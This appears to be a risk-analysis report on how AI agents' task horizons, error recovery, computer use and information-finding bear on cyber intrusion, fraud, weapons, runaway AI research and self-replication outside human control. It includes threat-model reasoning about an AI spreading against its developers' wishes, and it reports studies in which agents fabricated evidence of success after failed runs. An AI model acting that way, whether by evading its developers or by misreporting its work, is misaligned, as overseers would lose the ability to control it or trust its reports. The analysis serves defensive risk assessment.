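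AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. The longest task in AISI's test suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. With so few failures, the suite can't measure how quickly either model's success rate would fall on longer attacks.

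AISI also built two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent must attack from start to finish. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in these tests and found that performance would probably keep improving with more.

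If all 32 steps were equally hard and any error ended the attack, completing 6 attacks in 10 would require about 98.4% success per step, and completing 3 in 10 would require 96.3%. An increase of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks. These per-step rates are only illustrative, because agents can retry a step and some steps are much harder than others.

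The ranges are easier than many real targets. The networks are small, the attacker already has access at the start, and no defenders are looking for intruders. Suppose each step had a 3% chance of alerting someone who then ended the attack. An agent that never made a technical error would finish only 38% of its attempts, and one that would succeed 60% of the time without defenders would finish 23%. Defenders would also make retries harder, since a failed attempt might lead them to close the route the attacker had used. AISI is adding active defences to its tests.

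### Which dangers need long unaided work?

METR's definition of a task distinguishes one long task from many short ones. METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or AI systems could share the work. Debugging a complex system is one long task, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already happened. The table applies this distinction to the hazard domains, based on reasoning rather than measurement.

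| Hazard domain | Can a capable person divide the work? | What would long unaided execution add? |
|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Partly, since each discovery affects the next move | Attacks by less skilled people, and many attacks at once |
| Self-replication outside human control | No, because nobody is directing it | A basic requirement |
| Runaway AI research | Partly, and researchers do so now | Research that no longer waits for people |
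| Large-scale fraud | Yes, mainly by victim | Lower labour costs |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Largely, into questions and laboratory jobs | Less planning for the person |

People who misuse AI can get around a model's inability to finish long tasks by dividing the project into shorter ones, but this takes skill. An experienced hacker knows what to ask for next and can tell when an answer is wrong, so a model with a one-hour horizon might be nearly as useful to them as one with a week-long horizon. A novice may not know how to divide the project. Longer horizons therefore help novices more than experts with planning, although in weapons work a novice would still lack materials and laboratory skills.

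In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system can't count on a person to carry the work from one step to the next. A program trying to spread and survive against its developers' wishes would also face people trying to stop it, so it would need to work reliably for a long time. METR's measurements provide little evidence about this. Measuring a 99% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds 99% of the time, would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, according to METR, far more than it has. On Ord's model, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to a 99% horizon of 35 minutes, and the flatter curves in METR's data suggest the true figure may be shorter.

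### Is task length a shared bottleneck?

Several dangers clearly depend on AI's ability to finish long tasks. Intrusion, self-replication and runaway AI research all require work in which later steps build on earlier ones. Fraud and weapons projects also take a long time, but a capable person can keep them going with AI help on shorter tasks.

There is less evidence that task length is the requirement AI is furthest from meeting in each domain. It plausibly was for network intrusion until early 2026, when models began to complete AISI's ranges. Against real companies, avoiding detection may now be harder than sustaining a long attack. In AI research, agents still fail at many tasks lasting a few hours, but METR's results suggest that poor judgement about what is worth doing also seriously limits them. For self-replication, no comparable test shows which requirement AI is furthest from meeting.

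Misuse depends less than loss of control on how long a task AI can finish, because a person can make up for the AI's limits. A skilled criminal can supervise an agent and divide its work into shorter tasks, so an agent that can finish longer tasks mainly saves the criminal time. This matters most when time limits the number of crimes, since one person can oversee only so many intrusions at once. An AI system acting without human help has to manage the whole task itself.

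Finally, the length of task AI can finish is growing fast enough for AI to reach several danger thresholds close together. If one dangerous task takes an expert two working days and another takes eight, they are two doublings apart, or about seven months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. If task length on messy real work doubles only every seven months, the gap is 14 months. Defenders can release a software fix within seven months, but replacing a company's old computer systems may take more than 14.

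## Can AI notice and repair its own mistakes, and what would that unlock?

AI agents now repair many of their own mistakes, particularly when a clear error message appears immediately. They do much worse with mistakes that stay hidden for several steps, and they often fail to fix the ones they notice. Better recovery would let agents finish much longer tasks even if their accuracy at each step stayed the same. This would increase digital dangers the most, because an agent working on a computer can often try again.

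### Noticing, diagnosing and repairing

To recover from a mistake, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, and either undo the damage or try another approach. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to move into a project's folder. The command failed without showing any message, and the agent went on to build a whole website in the wrong place. Another agent saw an error message that showed only that a program was missing, but it concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder and built everything somewhere else. Some agents recognise a problem and still carry on as before. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which classifies agents' mistakes, lists this failure separately from misdiagnosis.

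If recovery needs all three abilities and they are independent, their success rates multiply. An agent that succeeds at each one 90% of the time repairs about 73% of its errors.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily correct a larger share of its own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors and the strongest model corrected 16.7%. The strongest model was initially right 94% of the time, against 66% for GPT-3.5. It probably corrected a smaller share because a strong model makes few easy mistakes, so the ones that remain are hard to fix. How well the models noticed errors also didn't predict how well they corrected them.

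### How recovery changes the odds

The earlier formula for a task of *n* steps, *p*ⁿ, assumes that any error ruins the task. Now suppose that the agent catches a share *r* of its failures and retries the step. Let *P* be its chance of eventually passing the step. It may pass at the first attempt, with probability *p*. If it fails but catches the failure, it is back at the same step with the same chance *P* as before. So

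*P* = *p* + (1 − *p*) · *r* · *P*,

which gives

*P* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*) · *r*).

The chance of finishing the task is *P*ⁿ. An agent's recovery rate, the share of its errors that it notices and repairs before they cause the task to fail, is slightly lower than *r* because some retries fail too. The table shows the results for an agent that gets each step right on the first attempt 90% of the time.

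| Share of failures caught and retried (*r*) | 8 steps | 32 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 3% | under 0.001% |
| 50% | 65% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 84% | 49% | 6% |
| 95% | 96% | 84% | 49% |

The results depend mainly on the share of failures that the agent misses. When *r* rises from 80% to 95%, that share falls from 20% to 5%, so the agent can handle tasks about four times as long at the same success rate. On 128-step tasks, this modest improvement raises the success rate from 6% to 49%. Success rates would rise similarly on every kind of long task that the agent had been failing because it missed its own failures, from bookkeeping to network intrusion. At the recent pace of growth in time horizons, a fourfold gain would otherwise take about seven months.

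The formula assumes that the agent can undo its errors, that retries use few resources, and that each retry has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. It also assumes that the agent never mistakes a correct step for an error and changes it.

Retries are probably not independent. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of AI models as long-term personal assistants, gave six systems the same targets in three separate runs. Targets that the same system missed in all three runs accounted for 64.8% of all failures. Two of the systems failed about 64% of their attempts. For those two, the share would have been only about 41% if all targets had been equally hard and the runs independent. These were fresh runs, not retries within a run, but a blind spot would presumably affect both. If *r* is 95% but one failure in five comes from a problem that the agent can never get past, its success rate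 on 32 steps falls from 84% to 45%.

### Models that spoil right answers and repeat wrong ones

In 2023, language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside help. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models by having them answer a question, criticise their answer and then answer again. On 200 school mathematics problems, two rounds of this reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 95.5% to 89.0%. When the researchers stopped the process as soon as an answer was correct, accuracy rose to 97.5%. GPT-4 could therefore fix some wrong answers, but it also spoiled right ones because it couldn't tell which were wrong.

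A model's errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. In every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers altered the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were affected too. In the formula, each uncaught error lowers *p* for later steps.

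Reasoning models mostly did not show this effect. Qwen3 models that think before answering kept a stable accuracy even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train models to aim for success instead of continuing a pattern, or that these models may treat each turn more independently because they no longer see their earlier reasoning.

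METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) also points to progress. Over a third of 31 failed runs by GPT-4 failed because the model repeated an action that had already failed, compared with only 2 of 32 by o1, an early reasoning model. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too soon. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step work, but less often on a test of logical reading.

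The older weakness persists in some models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on difficult science questions and found that more than 75% of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models often repeat a command that has just failed. Deleting the failed attempt from the agent's record leaves nothing to copy, but it also removes the information about what went wrong.

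### How often agents recover in practice

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) examined 1,259 runs in which agents used desktop programs and websites. Two AI models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents repaired 54.8% of 1,202 desktop errors and 32.8% of 201 web errors, typically within two or three steps. The web agent used a different model, so the gap doesn't come only from the type of task. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. For an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, that difference would raise success on 32-step tasks from 17% to 33%. Much smaller models do worse. In *ReflectPO* (2026), which used different tasks, Qwen3-8B repaired 18.7% of its faulty steps.

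Repairing only some errors seems to help little. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. The runs with full recovery may have involved easier tasks or fewer errors, so recovery may not explain the whole difference.

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a harsher sample of only errors that had already ruined a run. It took 619 failed runs by six agents, cut each one off at up to 25 steps after the decisive error, and had the same agent continue without any warning. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 25.5% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when it resumed 20 steps after the error. This is compatible with the much higher recovery rates in *When to Intervene?*, because *CUA-Recovery* included a run only if the agent had already failed to recover.

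Noticing the error made little difference. Agents completed the task in 15.6% of the runs in which they recognised a problem and 12.2% of those in which they didn't. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed 44.0% of its errors when it resumed five steps after them, the highest share of any agent, but it completed none of the tasks from that point. General ability was a poor predictor of whether an agent would notice its errors. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of a related set of tasks from a clean start but never noticed more than 18.5% of its earlier errors.

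The delay before errors become visible helps explain these results. Hu and colleagues found that the typical error became apparent only 17 steps after it occurred, when the agent had already built on it. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,794 runs by coding agents that used models from 2025. In failed runs, the decisive error typically came at step 7, but the first visible sign came only at about step 16. In 24% of failed runs, the agent then repaired the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of the wasted steps. In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and repaired it.

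In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually after the run could no longer be recovered. Anyone relying on the agent's report would miss the error.

Some tests of how well an agent recovers from failure record only which action works best afterward, so they can miss poor recovery. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a test cannot distinguish an agent whose two options succeed 90% and 80% of the time from one whose options succeed 20% and 10% of the time.

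### Which dangers allow a second try?

Software often gives agents the kind of feedback they need. In *LH-Bench* (2026), agents that turned designs into working websites repaired 70.3% of 590 errors. They fixed 47 of the 51 errors that programming tools reported in a structured form, but only one of six configuration errors, which gave only vague signals. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test on business software, found a similar pattern. With documentation available, agents recovered from 54.8% of the errors that arose when a command ran, but never from leaving out part of the task, which usually triggers no error message.

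Even a visible error can be hard to undo once it has changed something outside the conversation. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents after they had saved a wrong value and let another model take over. When a truthful note identified the error and gave the right value, the share of remaining items that the second model got right rose from 51% to 66%. When the researchers instead rewrote the record so that the agent seemed to have saved the right value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. Hiding an agent's past errors may stop it from copying them, but can leave it unaware of damage it still needs to repair.

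The hazard domains differ in how soon a mistake becomes apparent and whether another attempt is possible. The comparison below is an inference, because these studies measured recovery only in harmless tasks.

| Hazard domain | How soon does a mistake show? | Is a second try possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Often at once if a command fails | Yes, until defenders notice |
| Large-scale fraud | From minutes to weeks | Rarely with the same victim, easily with another |
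| Self-replication | Soon if a copy doesn't run | Yes, as long as a working copy survives |
| Runaway AI research | Minutes for faulty code, much longer for a poor idea | Yes, at the cost of time and computing power |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Sometimes only after days | Only with more time and materials, and not after a serious accident |

Retries cause longer delays when feedback is slow. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, and catches and retries every failure, will fail an average of about 3.6 times over 32 steps. If each failure adds a minute, the total delay is about four minutes. If each adds ten days in a laboratory, the project takes about five weeks longer, and at 50% accuracy per step the delay grows to 320 days. Physical work can also leave a machine in a situation it can't handle. *VLA-Corrector* (2026), a paper on robot control, notes that robots often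 can't recover on their own once they drift away from situations they know from training.

Defenders can also limit recovery by detecting failures. Suppose an intruder notices 95% of its failures, but each failure has a one-in-five chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack. The intruder can then retry after only 76% of its failures, and its chance of success over 32 steps falls from 84% to 43%. A fraudster loses less from a single failure because the next victim usually doesn't know about it, although a bank can stop many attempts at once by closing the fraudster's account.

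### Is recovery a shared bottleneck?

The dangers that depend on AI working unaided for long periods also depend on its ability to recover from its own mistakes. Like the ability to do longer tasks, better recovery would help novices more than experts, who can check the agent's work themselves.

Recovering from mistakes is plausibly one of AI agents' weakest skills in long computer work. Hu and colleagues report that the best agents on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, earn 77.7% of the available partial credit but fully complete only 44.3% of tasks. Agents therefore often get most of a task right and fail on a few steps. Better recovery could close this gap, but so could making fewer errors. In the experiment with truthful notes, models still got a third of the remaining items wrong after being told exactly what the error was and how to correct it, which suggests that recovery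 isn't the only thing missing. Someone who lacks the materials for a weapon is limited by that rather than by an AI's ability to recover from mistakes.

Many digital tasks offer easy substitutes for an agent's own ability to notice and repair mistakes. A second AI model can review the work, automatic tests can reveal faults, and backup copies can make mistakes reversible. An agent can also start over. With 90% accuracy per step and no recovery, it finishes a 32-step task only 3% of the time, but twenty independent attempts give it about a 50% chance of at least one success. That is about as good as a single attempt by an agent that catches 80% of its failures. Recovery is harder to replace when starting over means redoing a lot of work, as in a long research project, or when a failed attempt warns the target. If a failure would warn the target, recovery helps only with mistakes that nobody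 else notices.

Recovery could improve quickly, because developers can train it directly. Hu and colleagues trained a small open model on 8,577 examples in which an agent had repaired an earlier error. The model went from noticing 19.9% of its own errors to noticing 35.2%, compared with 23.6% after the same amount of training on ordinary successful runs. It also completed more tasks from a clean start. On web tasks of a kind it had not trained on, the share it completed in at least one of three attempts rose from 24.1% to 34.9%. But it still rarely recovered fully. Even when it resumed immediately after an error, the trained model completed only 4.7% of tasks, up from 1.2%.

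Defenders can make an attacker's mistakes harder to recover from. A company can lock an account after a few failed logins, show outsiders less informative error messages and investigate unusual failures promptly. These measures work against intrusion and some kinds of fraud because the defender controls the system under attack. They don't help when an agent makes and fixes its mistakes on its user's own computers, where it can prepare an attack or carry out AI research without anyone else seeing its failures.

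## Which dangers depend on AI operating ordinary computers and websites?

Online fraud and covert influence campaigns depend most on AI operating ordinary websites, because they run through pages built for people and require many visits. Network intrusion, coding and AI research mostly use typed commands, so an AI system that can't use graphical interfaces can still do them. The best agents now do better than ordinary users on short web tasks, but they finish fewer than half of long office jobs. For many dangerous purposes, a hired person or a conventional program can also operate the computer or website.

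### How a computer-use agent works

A computer-use agent works in a loop. It receives an instruction and a screenshot, chooses an action such as clicking, scrolling or typing, and then receives a new screenshot of the result. Some agents also receive an accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, fields and text on the screen. In the tests that *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes, the loop ends when the agent completes the task, an application crashes or the agent runs out of steps.

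In *OS-Omni*, Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on computers, phones and websites using only screenshots, because accessibility trees are incomplete or missing in some applications. Each agent received the current screenshot and its three most recent steps. It could no longer see an amount that was on the screen five steps ago, so it had to keep track of it in some other way.

The agent also sees still pictures of a screen that can change while it decides what to do. In a booking task from another test, the agent missed the close button on a pop-up window because the window kept moving.

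### Progress on OSWorld

The best-known early test is *OSWorld* (Xie and colleagues, 2024), which has 369 tasks in real operating systems. In 2025 XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains it, fixed more than 300 reported problems and released the new version as OSWorld-Verified. Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop*, an Italian trade article from March 2026, reports that GPT-5.2 completed 47.3% of the tasks and its successor GPT-5.4 75.0%, compared with 72.4% for humans. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that by August Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the top system 90.2%.

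GPT-5.4 outscored people, but it may not use a screen as well as they do. Digitalic reports Epoch AI's finding that many of the tasks take a person only a few minutes, that about 15% need only typed commands, and that another 30% allow shortcuts through a short program. Even if GPT-5.4 had solved all of those tasks with code, it must still have solved about 55% of the rest, so it had learned to use a screen.

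*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaced these short tasks with 108 office and everyday jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by combining receipts, bank records and an earlier report, and a new email changes the task partway through. When the test came out in June 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the jobs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of jobs under 45 minutes and none over 163 minutes, so their 50% time horizon on this kind of work was probably below 45 minutes. METR's estimate for the older Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks was about 12 hours.

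### Partial credit and full completion

OSWorld 2.0 has two scores that are easy to confuse in news reports and rankings. Each job has about 27 checkpoints on average, such as a correct amount in a form. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* defines full completion as the share of jobs in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score as the average share of checkpoints it passes per job.

The table combines results from the original paper, Snorkel AI's results page *OSWorld 2.0*, and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). Snorkel AI supports the test, and Yutori sells a competing agent that it includes in its own ranking. The last column can be calculated from the other two because a completed job earns full credit.

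| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not listed | 72.6% | unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not listed | 77.9% | unknown |

GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, so it should be compared with Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%. Comparing it with the 20.6% from June, which counts only fully completed jobs, would wrongly suggest that success had more than tripled. On its own, a partial score of 72.6% is compatible with any full completion rate from 0% to 72.6%. The agent might finish nearly three quarters of the jobs and make no progress on the others, or get nearly three quarters of the way through every job and finish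 none. Systems that Snorkel AI lists with partial scores of 68% to 73% fully completed 31% to 39% of the jobs, so that range is a reasonable guess for GPT-6 Astra, but not a measurement.

The two scores can rank models differently. GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but finishes fewer jobs. The 44.3% for Claude Opus 5 is uncertain because Snorkel AI also lists 31.4% for the same model at the same effort setting and doesn't explain the difference.

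Whether an agent's full-completion score or its partial-credit score matters more depends on the danger. A payment that lacks one required field doesn't go through, so partial completion is useless to the person trying to make it. But an agent that reliably completes most of a task is already useful to a criminal who is willing to finish the last few steps by hand.

### Better than people on some platforms

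The most recent detailed results come from *OS-Omni*, published in November 2026. Its 300 tasks each take people about 200 seconds and 68 actions on average, so they are much shorter than those in OSWorld 2.0. The human testers had basic software skills and hadn't seen the tasks before.

| Platform | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 95.8% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Websites | 76.9% | 87.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
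| Android phones | 72.6% | 81.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Mac computers | 79.8% | 54.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| iPhones | 75.2% | 41.7% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall average of any agent, at 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. Each platform has only 48 tasks, so one task is worth about two percentage points. For fraud, the result on websites matters most, and the best agent already scores higher than people there.

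The gap between models also affects misuse. Criminals may prefer open models, which they can run on their own computers without a company watching for abuse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strongest open model in the test, averaged 30.4%. Qwen 3.8 9B, which is small enough to run on cheap hardware, completed nothing.

Newer models than these now exist. Google claims that one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, leads in nearly all of a group of categories that includes computer use, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%.

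### Why agents fail

Inaccurate mouse clicks were the main problem on the original OSWorld. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and found that click errors and irrelevant actions were still important problems. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this version and 83.4% on the original.

On long jobs, managing the task now causes agents more trouble than controlling the mouse. Yuan and colleagues found that agents lose track of requirements, miss messages that arrive during the work, guess when they should ask the user, and submit results without checking them. Agents struggled most with information they hadn't been told, such as an employee number that appears only in an old report. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors and repairing them.

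These failures can do harm even when the user means well. In a mock banking application in *OS-Omni*, an agent sent the same transfer twice. In a travel application, an agent made five bookings but duplicated one and left out another. Yuan and colleagues describe an agent that uploaded a software project but exposed a secret access key in the process. An agent logged in to someone's accounts has that person's access, so such mistakes affect real money and data.

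The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes one safeguard, an optional setting that makes the agent ask its user before sensitive or irreversible actions. This can prevent an accidental second transfer, but it doesn't stop a fraudster using the agent, who will approve the action.

### Which dangerous activities need the screen?

An activity needs a screen if the only practical way to do it is through a page or application built for people. Much professional work doesn't need one. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam, a test with more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional subfields, and Yuan and colleagues note that only 34% of its public tasks list graphical software as the main tool. The table sorts dangerous activities the same way, but it relies on reasoning, not measurement.

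| Activity | Hazard domain | Does it need a screen? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts | Fraud, manipulation, self-replication | Usually |
| Running false personas and contacting victims | Fraud, manipulation | Often, though some services accept messages from programs |
| Ordering goods | Biological or chemical weapons, fraud | Usually |
| Moving through a company's network | Network intrusion | Rarely |
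| Writing code and running experiments | Runaway AI research | Rarely |
| Copying software to another machine | Self-replication | Not for the copying, but often for renting the machine |

An activity can require a computer without depending on AI to operate it. Suppose a fraud requires 10,000 website visits of ten minutes each. That is nearly 1,700 hours of work, or about ten months for one person working 40 hours a week. A weapons project that requires ten online orders of ten minutes each involves less than two hours of this work, which its organiser can easily spare. AI that operates websites therefore removes a real limit on the fraud but almost none on the weapons project, where obtaining restricted materials is much harder than filling in the order form.

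The number of visits matters less for loss of control. An AI system acting against its developer's wishes can't ask its user to fill in a form, so even one required web page could stop it unless it can operate the page itself, find a way around it or persuade someone to help.

### Substitutes for operating a screen

Where a company offers a programming interface, no agent has to look at a web page, but the company decides who may use the interface and what it allows. People used conventional programs to fill in web forms long before AI agents existed. These programs tend to fail when a page's layout changes, whereas an agent can look at the new layout and adapt.

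Developers now also build connectors, which let an agent call an application's functions by name instead of finding the right buttons. OSWorld-MCP tests agents that can use both connectors and the screen. The best 2025 system in its ranking scored 49.5% with up to 50 steps, so computer work remained difficult even with connectors.

Agents already do much of their computer work without using the screen. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and programming interfaces, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the screen. GPT-5.5 used far less computation, but its shortcuts often failed when a job required an exact result inside a particular application. In one job it edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Across 216 runs, the two models bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks. Website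 owners therefore can't assume that every agent will go through a warning or confirmation step on a page.

Hired people are the most flexible substitute for AI agents, and in June 2026 they were still cheaper on long jobs. Yuan and colleagues estimate that each attempt by GPT-5.5 cost about $25.50. It completed 13% of jobs, so each completed job cost about $196. A person doing the same job in 1.6 hours would have to charge more than $120 an hour to cost as much. The cheapest model, MiniMax M3, cost about $52 per completed job, or $33 an hour, but it finished fewer than 5% of them. On short web tasks, agents probably now have the advantage because they succeed more often than people do. Agents can also work in parallel, and a criminal who uses them doesn't have to trust hired people to keep quiet.

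### Checks that tell people from programs

Many websites try to keep programs out. The most familiar barrier is the CAPTCHA, a small test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out certain pictures. Websites also look for unusual speed or clicking patterns, restrict new accounts, and ask for a phone number or another link to a real person. Banks and cloud companies also check customers' identities.

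The benchmarks provide little evidence of how agents fare against these barriers. OSWorld 2.0 uses 31 websites that its developers host themselves, partly to avoid the blocks that real sites place on automated visitors. *OS-Omni* uses mock shops, banks and social networks for 180 of its 300 tasks. An agent that scores 87.5% on test websites could do much worse on real ones, even if the pages look the same.

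A CAPTCHA relies on people being better than programs at solving it, and that advantage is shrinking. When agents handle ordinary web pages better than people do, a harder puzzle may turn away more customers than agents. Many customers will also want an agent to shop or book for them, so a site that blocks all programs will lose legitimate business. Website owners therefore have reason to check who is responsible for a visitor instead of whether the visitor is human.

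Limits on volume apply whether a person or an AI agent is using the account, however skilled the agent is at operating websites. If a site lets each new account contact five strangers a day, a fraudster needs 2,000 accounts to reach 10,000 people in one day. The checks on opening accounts then become the main defence.

### Computer use and the four conditions

Computer use only partly meets the first condition for a cross-domain jump. Fraud and manipulation rely on it heavily, and self-replication and weapons projects may need it at certain points. Intrusion and AI research mostly don't need it, so even a perfect computer-use agent would barely change two of the most serious digital dangers.

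Skill at operating computers and websites is also unlikely to be the weakest requirement in several domains at once. On short web tasks, the best agents have passed the human level, so accounts, payment routes or the victims' caution are more likely to limit a fraud that relies on such tasks. Agents are still weak on long jobs, but mainly because they lose information and don't check their work. Fixing that would take an advance in memory or error recovery rather than better clicking, and such an advance would also help with intrusion and AI research.

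Most misuse can be done cheaply without AI that operates computers, which is the strongest reason to doubt that improvements in this skill would increase all these dangers at once. Criminal groups can hire people, and a lone weapons maker can place a few orders without AI. The alternatives are weakest for a person who wants to run thousands of conversations or accounts alone, and for an AI system without human helpers. Test scores show what agents could do in these cases, but not how often criminals already use them.

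Computer use most clearly meets the last condition, speed. OpenAI's score on OSWorld-Verified rose by almost 28 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the best full-completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 has more than doubled since June 2026. Website owners can lower a limit on new accounts within days, but replacing CAPTCHAs with reliable ways to establish who is responsible for an agent will take much longer, because websites, banks and AI companies would have to agree on how to do it.

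## Can AI find the knowledge it or its user lacks?

AI agents are good at finding published information, and when the task is done on a computer, they can often test whether what they found works. They help less when the knowledge is unpublished, depends on hands-on skill or can come only from an experiment. In biology, AI greatly improves how well untrained people do on written tasks. But the largest laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, found no clear increase in the number of people who completed the work.

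### How an agent fills a gap

Suppose an agent has to write a program that reads an unfamiliar type of file. It first has to recognise that it doesn't know the format, because a model that confidently invents an answer won't search for one. It then searches for documentation, chooses between conflicting descriptions, and runs specialist software that can open such files. Finally, it tests its program on a real file and uses any failure to decide what to look up next.

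Testing can make up for weak searching. If each answer an agent finds has a 30% chance of being right, reliably testing ten independent answers raises its chance of finding at least one that works to 97%. Slow tests make this much less practical, as they do for retries after a mistake.

Agents are better at some parts of this loop than others. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests in which models had to design plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. The models could find the genetic data they needed in online databases even when the instructions didn't specify which data or where to look. But they struggled to complete a whole design, making mistakes such as putting the pieces in the wrong order. Accuracy also fell under the more realistic conditions of *LABBench2* (2026), a test of biology research skills. It was 26% to 46% lower than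 on an older version of the test, partly because models had to find information and work with files, and partly because they had to write their own answers.

In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments over six rounds to make a protein cheaply. A robotic laboratory carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the cost fell to $422 per gram, compared with the previous best of $698. The biggest improvement came when GPT-5 gained access to the internet, a computer and data analysis tools. However, the team also improved its biological materials in that round, so the result doesn't show how much the new information helped. People chose the goal and set the limits of the experiments.

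### Why today's gaps are a poor guide to safety

If a model can look up the knowledge it lacks for a dangerous task, a developer has only a weak argument that this gap makes the model safe. The same ability to search and test could fill gaps in its knowledge of both network software and chemistry, without new training in either subject.

This also limits what developers can achieve by filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data. UK AISI describes early evidence that filtering can prevent a model from learning harmful skills, though how well it works in practice is unclear. An agent with a search engine could recover some of the missing material, so filtering should work best for knowledge that is hard to find or hard to understand without training.

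Test results can also become outdated when the model hasn't changed, because a model that fails a test with basic tools may pass it with better ones. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one leading model, and the model's success rate on cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text processing that a basic version needed.

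### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI help than with the tools they had before. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), safety researchers use the word mainly for gains that might increase risk, while researchers who study human performance use it for any measurable improvement. The paper avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies that AI helps, which the evidence doesn't always support.

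Studies usually compare people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. The table shows several ways to express the result, using one task from the laboratory trial described below. 68.8% of people with AI completed that task, compared with 55.3% of those without it.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
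|---|---|---|
| Difference | 68.8% − 55.3% | 14 percentage points |
| Ratio of success rates | 68.8% / 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Odds ratio | (68.8 / 31.2) / (55.3 / 44.7) | 1.8 |

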